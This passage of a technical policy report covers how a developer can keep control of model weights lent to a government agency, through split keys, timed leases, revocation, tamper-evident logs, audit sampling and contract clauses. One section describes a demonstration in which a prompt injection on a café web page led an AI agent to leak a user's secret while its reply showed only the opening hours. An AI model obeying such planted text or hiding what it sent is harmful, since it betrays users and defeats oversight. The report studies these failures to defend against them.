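| Developer | Developer | The developer's staff, who already have the weights |
| Agency | Agency | The agency's staff, or anyone who breaks into its key store |
| Third party | Third party | The third party's staff |
| Five holders, any three of whom can release | Any three holders | Any three holders acting together |

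If the developer holds the keys, no additional person is in a position to steal the model. The developer can also enforce the trust-chain condition without going to court. If the agency's server fails a check, the key service doesn't release the keys, and the agency can't use the model until it fixes the server.

An agency that holds the key can release it to any machine, even one the verifier has rejected. The developer can complain or sue, but by then the weights may already be on an unapproved machine.

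A third party with no stake in the evaluation, such as an auditing firm, could apply the agreed rules. It would need security clearances and its own well-guarded hardware security module (HSM), and it would become a target for anyone who wanted to steal the model. The developer would want to know whether the government could order the third party to release a key.

### A three-of-five example

Several holders can share the data key so that no one of them has it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. It hides the key in the equation of a curve and gives each holder one point on the curve. To require three holders, the developer picks a quadratic and does the arithmetic modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. With a toy key of 42 and the prime 101, the equation could be:

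*f*(*x*) = 42 + 7*x* + 3*x*² (mod 101)

The five shares are *f*(1) = 52, *f*(2) = 68, *f*(3) = 90, *f*(4) = 17 and *f*(5) = 51. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three holders can work out the key, *f*(0). Holders 1, 2 and 3 would calculate 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 are dishonest and pool their shares. For every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one quadratic fits both that key and their two points, so they learn nothing about which key is right. The same holds for a real key with 2²⁵⁶ possible values. They can't block a release either, because the other three holders are enough. They could still contribute false shares, which would produce a wrong key without showing who had lied. The developer can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each share at the start, so anyone can check the share later. The greater danger is that the two dishonest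 holders need to bribe or hack only one more holder to recover the key.

If three holders are unavailable, the remaining two cannot unlock the model, just as two dishonest holders cannot. This should be rare. If each holder is unavailable on 5% of days, independently of the others, at least three will be unavailable on about 0.12% of days, compared with 5% for a single holder. But holders who use the same cloud provider may become unavailable together, so the real figure could be much higher. If three holders lose their shares permanently, the developer can encrypt its own copy of the model again and create new shares.

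A three-of-five scheme is a poor choice for a developer that wants a veto. With one share, the developer can't stop the other four holders from releasing the key. It would need three shares to block a release, and with three it could also release the key alone. A four-of-five scheme avoids this if the developer holds two shares and three other holders have one each. Those three can't release the key without the developer, and the developer needs two of them to agree.

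Each holder should check the server's attestation and encrypt its share of the key so that only the attested server can read it. The holders should never send their shares to one office to rebuild the key, because that office would then have the whole key.

### Keys on a classified network

An agency has good reasons to refuse a key service that the developer runs remotely. Isolated networks would have difficulty reaching it. Each request would reveal to the developer when a classified server had started, and might reveal its software versions. An outage at the developer, or a foreign state's attack on it, would lock the server. The developer could also cut off an evaluation that was going badly for it.

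The obvious compromise is to put the key service inside the agency's network. Nvidia describes a design in which the developer loads its keys and release policy into a key service on the customer's premises, and Fortanix offers its HSM for on-premises use. The developer keeps the "exclusive control" of the weights that Nvidia claims for this design only if the agency can't change the release policy alone. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* assigns responsibility for key release to the platform's provider and a "key-release authority", which the developer and agency have to name in their agreement. They could configure the HSM to require a smart card from each of them for any policy change.

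The HSM should also require a new signed permission from the developer each day. If it released keys until it received a revocation, the agency could keep its access by not delivering the revocation. Somebody could carry the daily permission in by hand, or it could arrive through a data diode, a device that lets data travel only one way. The agency would reveal nothing by receiving it. As in the passport model, the developer would have to trust the verifier inside the network.

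Another option is to lock the key to one chip in advance. *Tessera*, a design for small accelerators in edge devices, shows how this could work. In *Tessera* (2026), each chip has a private key that software can't read. The developer encrypts the model's key together with the hash of the approved program, using the chip's public key:

package = Enc(*pk*(chip), *k* ‖ H(program))

The chip opens the package and uses the key only if the program requesting it has the right hash. No message has to leave the building. But the package works for as long as the chip does, so the developer can't withdraw it. An agency with a 30-day access window would need a chip that also enforced an end date, which would require a clock that the agency's administrators couldn't change.

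### A 30-day window with 24-hour leases

A *lease* is permission to use the key for a limited time. In this invented example, the window runs from 09:00 on day 1 to 09:00 on day 31. The developer runs the key service, and each lease lasts 24 hours. The server must pass a new check to renew its lease. If the lease isn't renewed, the approved program must stop answering prompts and wipe the key and the weights from memory.

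| Time | What happens | Access lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | The server passes and receives the key | Day 2, 09:00 |
| Days 2–11, 09:00 | The server passes ten more checks | Day 12, 09:00 |
| Day 12, 09:00 | The check fails | No access |
| Day 12, 16:00 | The server passes a new check | Day 13, 16:00 |
| Days 13–20, 16:00 | The server passes eight checks | Day 21, 16:00 |
| Day 20, 18:00 | The developer revokes access | Day 21, 16:00 |
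| Day 23, 16:00 | The developer restores access | Day 24, 16:00 |
| Days 24–30, 16:00 | The server passes seven checks | Day 31, 09:00 |
| Day 31, 09:00 | The window closes | No access |

The failure on day 12 has an innocent cause. The server crashed just before 09:00, and a technician restarted it with a newer GPU driver that nobody had registered. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the operator to relaunch a machine in an emergency, but relaunching never gives the operator the keys. If the relaunch changes a measured component, the key service withholds the keys until somebody has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement, which takes seven hours in the example. Going back to the old driver might be quicker. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises keeping the old measurements when the software inside the protected machine changes, so that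 the operator can go back.

On day 20 the developer learns of a flaw in the approved program and disables the key. It approves a repaired version on day 23. Altogether the agency loses 55 of its 720 hours.

The server in the example renews at the last minute, so a brief outage at the key service would stop the evaluation. Requesting a new 24-hour lease every 12 hours would be better. The agency would then have at least 12 hours to fix a missed renewal, and access would still end within 24 hours of the last successful check.

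### How long access continues after revocation

In the example, the developer revoked access two hours after a renewal, so the server could keep running for another 22 hours. The longest possible delay is:

longest delay = *L* + *c*

Here *L* is the length of the lease and *c* is the age of the oldest revocation data that the key service will accept. When the developer disables a key in its own service, *c* is zero and access ends within 24 hours. The delay is longer if the revocation comes from someone else. Suppose Nvidia withdraws a GPU's certificate and the verifier refreshes its copy of the revocation list every 12 hours. The server could renew its lease just before the refresh and run for up to 36 hours after the withdrawal. On an isolated network where someone brings in a new list once a week, the delay could reach eight days.

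Stored copies of this kind are common enough that Nvidia's licence terms cover them. Customers that offer Nvidia's attestation service to others must publish how often they store its results and warn that Nvidia may update those results more often.

Even 22 hours is long enough for someone to steal the model, since a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. The agreement should therefore require the agency to switch off the server as soon as the developer calls about a serious flaw. Shorter leases also help, but with a one-hour lease, any outage longer than an hour would stop the evaluation.

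Disabling a key does not by itself affect a server that is already running. In Nvidia's acceptance test, once the developer disables a model's key, the model fails to decrypt the next time it starts. Until then, the server doesn't need the key because the weights are already in memory. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that even Blackwell chips leave the weights unencrypted in GPU memory, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Whichever account of Blackwell is right, a running program can use the weights.

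The lease therefore works only if the approved program enforces it. The agency can't alter the program without changing its measurement, but the agency may control the clock the program relies on. If the program takes the time from the host machine, an administrator could slow that machine's clock and stretch a 24-hour lease to a week. The program should take the time from a signed source outside the agency's control, or each lease should also allow only a fixed number of answers.

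### Deletion when the window closes

At 09:00 on day 31, the program wipes the weights and the data key from memory, and the agency turns the server off. Nvidia's sample configuration keeps temporary model files only in memory, so those disappear too. The developer then destroys the master key it made for this agency, including any backups. Every encrypted copy left on a drive or backup tape becomes unreadable, provided nobody has kept the data key.

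These steps can't prove that nobody kept a readable copy of the weights. Suppose two agencies go through the same 30 days, and on day 5 an administrator at one of them uses a flaw in the approved program to copy the weights to another machine. Both servers pass the same checks and send the developer the same signed record of deletion. Unless something else recorded the transfer, the developer can't tell the two agencies apart.

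The developer cannot revoke or update a stolen copy on a machine that never contacts the key service. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar argument about powerful open-weight models, which he says are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. An agreement can set a penalty for keeping a stolen copy, but somebody has to find the copy before the penalty can be enforced.

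### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft open standard for key release. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, summed up the aim as "WCM protects the model from the customer." For government access, the customer would be the agency that receives a covered model.

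The manifest identifies the weights and sets a release policy, which lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence a machine must supply. Both the developer and a "custodian" sign the manifest. Siddique explains the rest of the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key service stores the approved manifest's identity in advance so that a requester can't substitute a looser policy with valid signatures of its own. The service encrypts the model's key for the machine that supplied the evidence. That machine must renew its authorisation regularly. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

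This is close to the lease in the example above, but in Siddique's account the custodian runs the key service. If the agency were the custodian, it would control key releases, and the developer would again have to rely on the agency's word. A developer using WCM for the access window should run the key service itself or choose an independent custodian.

The public demonstration runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, using a placeholder key and synthetic attestation evidence rather than evidence from real chips. When Siddique ran it, the program with the approved measurement received the key and the one with a changed measurement did not. OPAQUE also supplies 91 tests, and its software passes all of them, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They are good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly,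 but they don't test whether the hardware protects a key.

OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. Those tests are more relevant, but still much smaller in scale than running a model across dozens of GPUs. Siddique also acknowledges that the software marking a lease as expired does not prove that the machine has wiped its memory.

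The specification has not reached version 1.0, and Siddique wrote that an open format needs independent implementations. Nobody appears to have announced one by early December 2026. An agency and a developer could write their release policy in the manifest's format now, but they would have to test the key exchange on the servers that will hold the model.

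## Logging access and auditing the logs

The access logs in the federal framework, as reported by Axios, might be only a list of names and times. Such a list would not have revealed that the administrator in the earlier example copied the weights on day 5. An investigator would need to know who used the model, on which attested machine and under whose authority, and what data left that machine.

### What the log should contain

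| Event | What the entry records | Separate record to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The person and the approval that covers the work | The agency's staff and clearance records |
| Attestation | The server, the nonce, the measurements and the result | The verifier's own log |
| Key release | The key, the server, and the start and end of the lease | The developer's key service |
| Session | Start, end, the hash of the model's manifest and the number of prompts | The lease times |
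| Administrative change | The person, the change, the approver and the new measurements | Repair orders and delivery records |
| Outgoing data | The contents or their hash, the size, the recipient and the reason | The network equipment's count of data sent |

Every entry also needs a time and a session number, so that an auditor can trace a file that left the building back to a session, a key release, an attestation result and a person. The log should also record refused attempts, because a series of refused key requests at night may be the first sign of an attack.

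A log can easily fail to show who took an action or on whose authority. If six administrators share an account, the log can't show which of them changed the firmware. Evaluators also use AI agents that work for hours without anyone typing. The person or institution an agent acts for is its *principal*, the term used in a draft submitted to the IETF in April 2026. Log entries for an agent's actions should name the agent and its principal, and cite the written approval for the work.

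The developer and the agency will have to agree on a format for these entries. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, found that no standard for AI agents' audit records had been widely adopted. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format that covers messages, tool use, the model's written reasoning and system events, but it is still a draft.

Sending data out is the hardest event to record reliably, because a program could send the data first and write the log entry later or never. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system that stops the protected program from sending anything until a log in a second protected environment has confirmed an entry with the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.

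In a demonstration of CORDE, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address, and the agent followed it. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request with the secret in it. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user could discover it by checking the log.

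CORDE added only 0.44% to the average time across 723 test tasks, which averaged 18.5 outside requests each. However, Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator avoids any trick that would leave evidence, such as hiding a secret in coded text. That assumption is fair for a company with customers to lose, but poor for a spy who expects to be gone before anybody reads the log.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) addresses when a program may treat a log entry as safely stored. If the log confirms an entry that exists only in one machine's memory, a crash could erase it after the data has been sent. CORDE's log software normally replies before its servers have agreed on a new entry, so Shiina and colleagues made it wait for that agreement. A key service should also wait for it before releasing a key.

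### Keeping prompts out of the log

The most complete log would hold every prompt and answer in full, which would make it a second store of secrets alongside the weights. The prompts might describe classified networks, and the answers might contain working attacks. Anyone who stole the log would learn what the government can and can't test for. The developer might also see prompts that the agency has reason to withhold.

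*Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety tests on a confidential model, takes the opposite approach and requires the protected program to keep nothing between runs, so that no trace of the prompts remains. If an agency also applied this rule to its logs, auditors would have no records to review.

As a compromise, the agency could log a hash of a prompt instead of the prompt itself. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines SCITT, an IETF standard under which people submit signed statements to a log and get receipts. If a statement is too sensitive to send, they can sign and submit its hash. The agency would keep the prompt in its own protected storage, and an auditor could later check that the stored prompt still matches the hash.

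A plain hash doesn't hide something that a reader can guess. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, explains that anyone with a list of hashed email addresses can hash likely addresses and look for matches. Test answers are even easier to guess. If a model replied A, B, C or D, a reader needs at most four attempts. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number *s* to each prompt or answer before hashing it:

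entry = H(*s* ‖ text)

The agency stores *s* with the text and shows both to the auditor. A reader without *s* cannot test a guess about the text. When the agency deletes the prompt, it also deletes *s*. The entry then reveals nothing about the text, and the rest of the log still verifies. The agency must save the text before it logs the hash because, as Valsorda notes of his own system, losing an original looks exactly like refusing to produce it.

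The developer and the agency can also split the log. The developer's part would hold attestation results, key releases, session times and the volume of outgoing data, while the agency's would hold names, prompts and answers. Both parts would use the same session numbers so an authorised person could match them. The developer might see "evaluator 14" without learning the NSA employee's name.

Even the developer's part of the log can reveal something about the agency's work. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn that someone who compares a log with other stored data can work out the order in which things happened. If the developer saw a burst of sessions on the night of a foreign crisis, it could infer what the agency was working on. The agency could send the developer daily totals instead, but this would make single incidents harder to spot.

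Someone still has to read some of the prompts, since a hash can't show whether an evaluator was testing the model or using it for a personal project. A reviewer with the right clearance could read the originals for a sample of sessions on the agency's premises and tell the developer only whether each session was within the rules. The draft submitted to the IETF allows fields to be removed if even the reviewer may not see them. Whoever removes a field records the removal and a hash of the original value. If the field is a name from a list of 200 people, the hash must also include a secret random number, because otherwise someone with the list could hash every name and find the match.

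Shiina and colleagues tried replacing the human reviewer with a second AI agent. After the café leak, this agent examined the saved messages inside the protected environment and reported the cause without repeating the secret. The report went into the log before it went to the operator. This could save time on a large log, but the second agent reads the same malicious text that misled the first, so a cleared person should check its important findings.

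### Making changes to the log detectable

An administrator who has done something wrong has a reason to edit the log. The oldest defence is a *hash chain*, which combines log entries the way a TPM's running value combines measurements. If somebody changes entry 500, every later value changes too.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with protecting the entries made before a break-in. In their approach, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the original. An intruder who breaks in on day 12 finds only the current key, so they can't forge entries from day 11.

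A hash chain has two drawbacks. An operator who controls the whole log can change entry 500 and recompute every later hash without being detected, unless someone else has kept one of the original later hashes. To check a single entry, an auditor has to process every entry between it and the latest hash.

A Merkle tree removes the second drawback. It hashes entries in pairs until one root remains, like the public software log described earlier. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact rules for the logs that browsers use to check websites' certificates:

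entry: H(0 ‖ *e*), pair: H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The 0 and the 1 keep anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Suppose a log has eight entries and an auditor wants proof that entry 3 is among them. The log supplies three hashes: *h*₄ for entry 4, *h*₁₂ for the first pair, and *h*₅₆₇₈ for the second half of the tree. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get *h*₃ and then computes:

*h*₃₄ = H(1 ‖ *h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
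*h*₁₂₃₄ = H(1 ‖ *h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)
root = H(1 ‖ *h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the log's published root, entry 3 is in the log. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes. SHA-256, the usual hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so the proof takes 640 bytes. A list of all the entries' hashes would take about 33.6 million bytes.

The operator regularly signs a *checkpoint*, which contains the number of entries and the root. Anyone with an old checkpoint can ask for a *consistency proof* that the current log still contains all the old entries in the same order. For the log above, the proof takes at most 21 hashes. An operator who has deleted an old entry can't produce it. Entries made since the last checkpoint don't have this protection, so if checkpoints are an hour apart, an administrator has up to an hour to remove an entry.

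Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that none of this prevents a *split view*, in which the operator shows different logs to different people. The agency could show the developer a clean log and show its own inspectors the real one, and both would pass every check.

Witnesses make a split view much harder. A *witness* is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof. The format in *tlog cosignature* attaches these signatures to the checkpoint, so a reader can reject any checkpoint with too few signatures. If there are *n* witnesses and a reader requires *m* signatures, any two accepted checkpoints share at least 2*m* − *n* signers. With five witnesses, the operator would need three dishonest ones to maintain two versions if readers require four signatures, but only one if they require three.

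The witnesses should also be independent of each other. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world, but trust in all of them depends on one team's reputation. For an access window, the developer, the agency's inspector general and an outside assessor would be more natural witnesses.

Outside witnesses would also suit the closed log suggested earlier for an agency's testing tools. In a design by Mih (2026), the operator keeps the entries, mostly as hashes, and sends only the checkpoints to a witness. The witness learns how many entries there are and when the log grew. If the agency considers that sensitive, it can send checkpoints at fixed times and add dummy entries. Mih's proposal is an individual draft without IETF endorsement, though it uses well-tested methods.

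CORDE avoids witnesses by running the log in protected hardware that the operator isn't supposed to be able to alter. This is simpler, but the log depends on the same kind of hardware as the server it monitors, and a flaw in that hardware could compromise both. An agency could reasonably use protected hardware and witnesses together.

### Finding events that nobody recorded

None of these methods helps if an event never reached the log. A Merkle tree can prove that nobody changed the entries, but not that they are true or complete. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only who made it, and that people can choose which statements to register. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies ways to catch a server that hides stolen weights in ordinary answers. The method fails if the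 server sends an answer that isn't logged, or one that differs from the logged version.

Sequence numbers expose some omissions. In CORDE, a reader sends a fresh random number and gets back a signed reply with the latest entry number. If the latest entry is 4,212, the reader should receive entries 1 to 4,212 and will notice if entry 3,077 is missing. The random number also prevents anyone from hiding an embarrassing entry by passing off an older reply as current. But a program that bypasses the log doesn't use up a number, so it leaves no gap.

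To find those events, the auditor needs records that somebody else keeps. In the earlier example with 24-hour leases, the developer's key service granted 28 leases and refused one. If the agency's log lists only 27 grants, either somebody has removed an entry or the logging failed. A session on day 22, when the server had no valid lease, would be much more serious because it would mean somebody was running the model without the developer's permission.

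The same comparison could have exposed the theft on day 5. If the log accounts for two gigabytes of outgoing data but the network equipment counted a terabyte, somebody has to explain the difference. This works only if the thief used the network and couldn't alter the network records, so a different team should keep those records.

Shiina and colleagues made this kind of comparison on their own system. All 13,402 requests that the outside servers received from the test tasks matched entries in the log, including their contents. The test shows the method is practical when both sets of records are detailed. Network equipment usually handles only encrypted traffic, so its records can confirm the amount of data and the destination but not the contents.

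### Carrying out an audit

Suppose an auditor reviews a 30-day window in which evaluators held 10,000 sessions. The auditor first agrees with both sides on which servers, dates, rules and records the audit will cover. The auditor then obtains a signed checkpoint of every log, before anyone at the agency knows which entries will matter. Later edits would then show up as failed consistency proofs.

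The auditor should also request a new attestation report without warning, using its own nonce. The report will reveal a change since the last scheduled check only if the server has remeasured the affected part, which is a weak point of current technology. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft for public review, describes attestation at launch as established and continuous attestation at runtime as "largely undefined".

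Some events are rare enough to check in full. The auditor can compare all key releases with the developer's records, read every administrative change and add up all outgoing data. A sample is more realistic for the 10,000 sessions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* lists checks that would suit each sampled session. The auditor would verify the attestation report and confirm that the stored answer matches its hash, that the stored input matches the agency's original file and that the time comes from a trusted source. A cleared reviewer would then read the prompts to judge whether the session was within the rules.

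The size of the sample determines what the auditor is likely to find. If *b* of *N* sessions break the rules, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is about:

1 − (1 − *b*/*N*)ⁿ

If 20 of 10,000 sessions are bad, an auditor who makes 300 checks has about a 45% chance of finding at least one. To reach 95%, the auditor needs about 1,500 checks by the formula, or about 1,390 if no session is picked twice. At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours and 1,390 take about 230, or nearly six weeks of one person's work.

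Random checks can reveal repeated misuse but are likely to miss a single event. If a thief needed only one session, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check all the outgoing data, not just a sample. Finding one bad session also may not be enough to establish a pattern. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages contain hidden data, 460 random checks will find one with 99% confidence, but finding 100 takes 12,460 checks, more than the number of sessions in this example.

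All these figures hold only if nobody can predict the sample. An administrator who knew which sessions the auditor would open could misuse the others. Rinberg and colleagues suggest drawing the sample inside protected hardware. Without such hardware, the developer and the agency could each pick a secret random number, exchange hashes of the numbers, then reveal the numbers and use both to select the sessions. The hashes stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

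An auditor can plant test events to check whether the log records what it should. With the approval of a few senior people, the auditor might log in with a test account, send a harmless marked file to an outside address, and ask for a key from an unapproved server. All three attempts should appear in the log with the right times, and the agency's security team should react to at least the last two. In a harsher test, Shiina and colleagues made the log fail on purpose and confirmed that outgoing requests stopped. An agency should try that before the model arrives, because if a server keeps working without its log, an attacker has a reason to break the log first.

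The auditor will almost certainly find exceptions, and most will have ordinary explanations, such as a clock that ran four minutes slow or a repair that nobody recorded. Each exception needs a named person to explain it, a deadline, and evidence for the explanation. If an original is missing because "the disk failed", the auditor should check the disk before accepting that explanation. If the auditor finds a breach, they should expand the sample to include every session by the same person or on the same server.

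The report should list the checkpoints, the number of sessions checked, the exceptions found and which of them remain unexplained. It should also state how large a problem the sample could have missed. For example, a check of 300 sessions could find no violations more than half the time even if there were 20. The agency may need a classified version that includes the prompts, and the developer a shorter one, but both should contain the same counts.

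### TRACE, a proposed standard for the records

Auditing would be easier if every vendor's records used the same format. In June 2026, OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, introduced a common format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over the format's governance. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi support TRACE.

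A TRACE record is a signed file about one run of an AI agent. The example in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) identifies the model and the hash of its weights, the type of protected hardware and its measurement, the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data, and the verifier's result. It gives only the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript, so the record can leave the agency without the prompts. Most of the format comes from existing standards:

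| Standard | What it contributes to a TRACE record |
|---|---|
| RATS and EAT | The attestation claims and the outer format |
| EAR | The verifier's result |
| SLSA | Evidence of how the software was built |
| SPIFFE | The identity of the running program |
| SCITT | An entry in an append-only log |
| MCP and A2A | The agent's calls to tools and other agents |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | A list of the model's components |

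The TRACE record format has some gaps for government access. The example record identifies the program that ran but not the person who used it or the approval for the work, and it has no entry for key releases. It also links to a public registry, which an agency doing classified work would have to replace with a private one. An agency could log the missing items separately and use the TRACE record for the attestation and session entries.

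Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* calls TRACE a "tamper-proof receipt". "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, because a reader can detect a changed record but can't force an operator to produce a missing one. OPAQUE cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to adopt the format. A TRACE record could have shown which policy was supposed to be in force, but it might have omitted a break-in through a route the logging software didn't monitor.

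TRACE is still at an early stage. Version 0.1 is a "developer preview" that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. It supports Nvidia's H100 and protected machines from Intel and AMD. Support for protected GPUs in general is planned for version 0.2. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so the figure is a poor measure of how many organisations use it. OPAQUE's announcement names chipmakers and a research institute as partners, but it doesn't name any government agency that relies on the records.

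## Writing the condition into agreements and enforcing it

When an agency runs a covered model on an unapproved server, it is a breach only if somebody promised to use approved servers. That promise could go into several kinds of document, and the choice of document determines who can complain about a breach and what remedy they can get.

### Where the condition could sit

| Document | Who can invoke the condition | What they can get | Effect of the executive order |
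|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement under the voluntary framework | Developer and agency | The developer can withhold the model and perhaps claim money | 3(b)(ii) invites security terms; 3(c) gives no power to make a developer sign |
| Research or testing agreement | Developer and agency | Usually only the right to end the agreement | Doesn't depend on the order |
| Procurement contract | The agency's contracting officer, or the supplier for promises made to it | The agency can stop payment or end the contract; the supplier can claim money | 3(c) doesn't restrict what the government demands as a buyer |
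| Authorisation to operate | An official inside the agency | The official can shut the system down | The order leaves this power alone |
| Statute | Whoever Congress names | Whatever Congress provides, such as fines or court orders | 3(c) and 5(c) don't bind Congress |

The access agreement is the obvious place to write the condition for the 30-day window. Section 5(c) prevents a developer from suing on the order itself, but it doesn't cancel rights created by a separate contract. The developer should therefore write each promise into the agreement in full, because a phrase such as "protections consistent with the order" would leave the developer with almost nothing to enforce.

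CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already has agreements with the main developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, when the centre had already completed more than 40 assessments. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and that evaluators from other agencies may take part. Such a version would be more useful to a thief than the public one, so a trust-chain clause should bind every agency whose staff handle the model. The Commerce Department itself should sign the agreements because CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

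If an agency hires a cloud company to run the receiving environment, it can put the condition in that company's contract. The developer isn't a party to that contract, so it normally couldn't sue to enforce it unless the contract clearly gives the developer that right.

An authorisation to operate is an official's written decision to accept a system's risks and let it handle government data. Attestation can serve as evidence for this decision, as Kashyap argued in Federal News Network, so an agency could adopt the condition this way without negotiating with anyone. But the official who imposes the condition can also waive it, and the developer has no say.

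The government could make waivers harder by binding many agencies at once. CISA issues Binding Operational Directives to civilian agencies, and the Committee on National Security Systems sets rules for classified systems such as the NSA's. Section 2 of the White House order directed both bodies to strengthen federal cyber defences within 30 days. Requiring agencies to run covered models only on attested machines would fit that task. The rule would impose duties on officials, not developers, so Section 3(c) would not prevent it.

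### What the 2026 bills would change

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would establish CAISI in law, authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, and have it write voluntary standards for AI security. A trust-chain standard would fit among these, but agencies would not have to follow it.

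The authors then split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the most relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought a combined bill could get a vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

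The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers could make the auditor work on their premises and forbid copying. The government's duties are lighter. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to limit who sees confidential reports and protect them from unauthorised access, but the bill would not require the government to attest its own machines and sets no rules for weights that an agency holds.

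That omission would matter if someone stole a developer's weights from an agency. The bill counts unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The agency would have no matching duty to tell the developer, so the access agreement would have to create one.

The bill's emergency powers come closest to a trust chain requirement. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and could base the restriction on the presence or absence of "specified safeguards or security measures". An order could therefore allow a model to run only on attested servers. A first order would last at most 45 days, the developer could get a hearing, and each day of violation could cost up to $10 million. These powers apply to the developer's conduct, so they would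 not help a company worried about an agency's server.

States would lose the power to impose most new verification duties on developers, but they could still set conditions for the AI their own governments buy, such as requiring a trust chain in purchase contracts.

### A clause in plain words

The draft below assumes that the weights sit on an agency's servers for 30 days. The deadlines are suggestions.

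| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Claims to prove | The agency will run the model only on the servers listed in Annex A. Before each key release, every server will prove its hardware identity, firmware, security settings, software and the hash of the model's manifest. |
| Verifier | An assessor approved by both sides will run the verifier. Neither side may replace the assessor alone. |
| Updates | The agency will install security fixes within 72 hours and other required updates within 14 days. The assessor will accept or reject each new reference value within 24 hours. |
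| Failures | Both sides will respond as Annex B requires. |
| Emergencies | One named official and one named officer of the developer may jointly suspend a check for up to 48 hours. They will first record the reason. They may not suspend signature checks or logging. |
| Audit | The developer may choose an auditor with the necessary clearance. The auditor may make one unannounced visit during the window and another in the following 30 days. |
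| Exit | Within 24 hours of the window's end, the agency will wipe the weights and keys. It will send the developer a signed record from each server, the final log checkpoint and a statement by a named official. |
| Later leaks | For five years, the agency will tell the developer within 24 hours of any sign that somebody has copied the weights. |
| Compensation | If the agency runs the model on an unlisted machine, it will pay a fixed sum from money already set aside. |

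Annex B would set out a different response for each kind of failure:

| Failure | First response | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is unavailable | The server finishes its current lease | Both sides switch to a backup verifier within 12 hours |
| Firmware is genuine but out of date, with no serious flaw | The developer renews the key for up to 72 hours | No more renewals until the agency updates it |
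| Somebody finds a serious flaw in approved software | The agency turns the server off within an hour of the developer's call | The key returns once a repaired version passes |
| A signature is invalid or a measurement is unknown | The developer withholds the key | The agency isolates the machine and the assessor investigates |
| There are signs that the weights have left | The agency turns off every server that holds them | Access ends unless the developer agrees to resume |

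Smaller penalties are easier to apply than ending the agreement. If termination were the only penalty, the developer would almost never use it, because few companies would withdraw from a national-security review over an unregistered driver. The agency would soon learn that small failures have no consequences.

The update deadlines exist because approval goes out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* similarly argues that, in model testing, a one-time certificate fails for systems that change between measurements.

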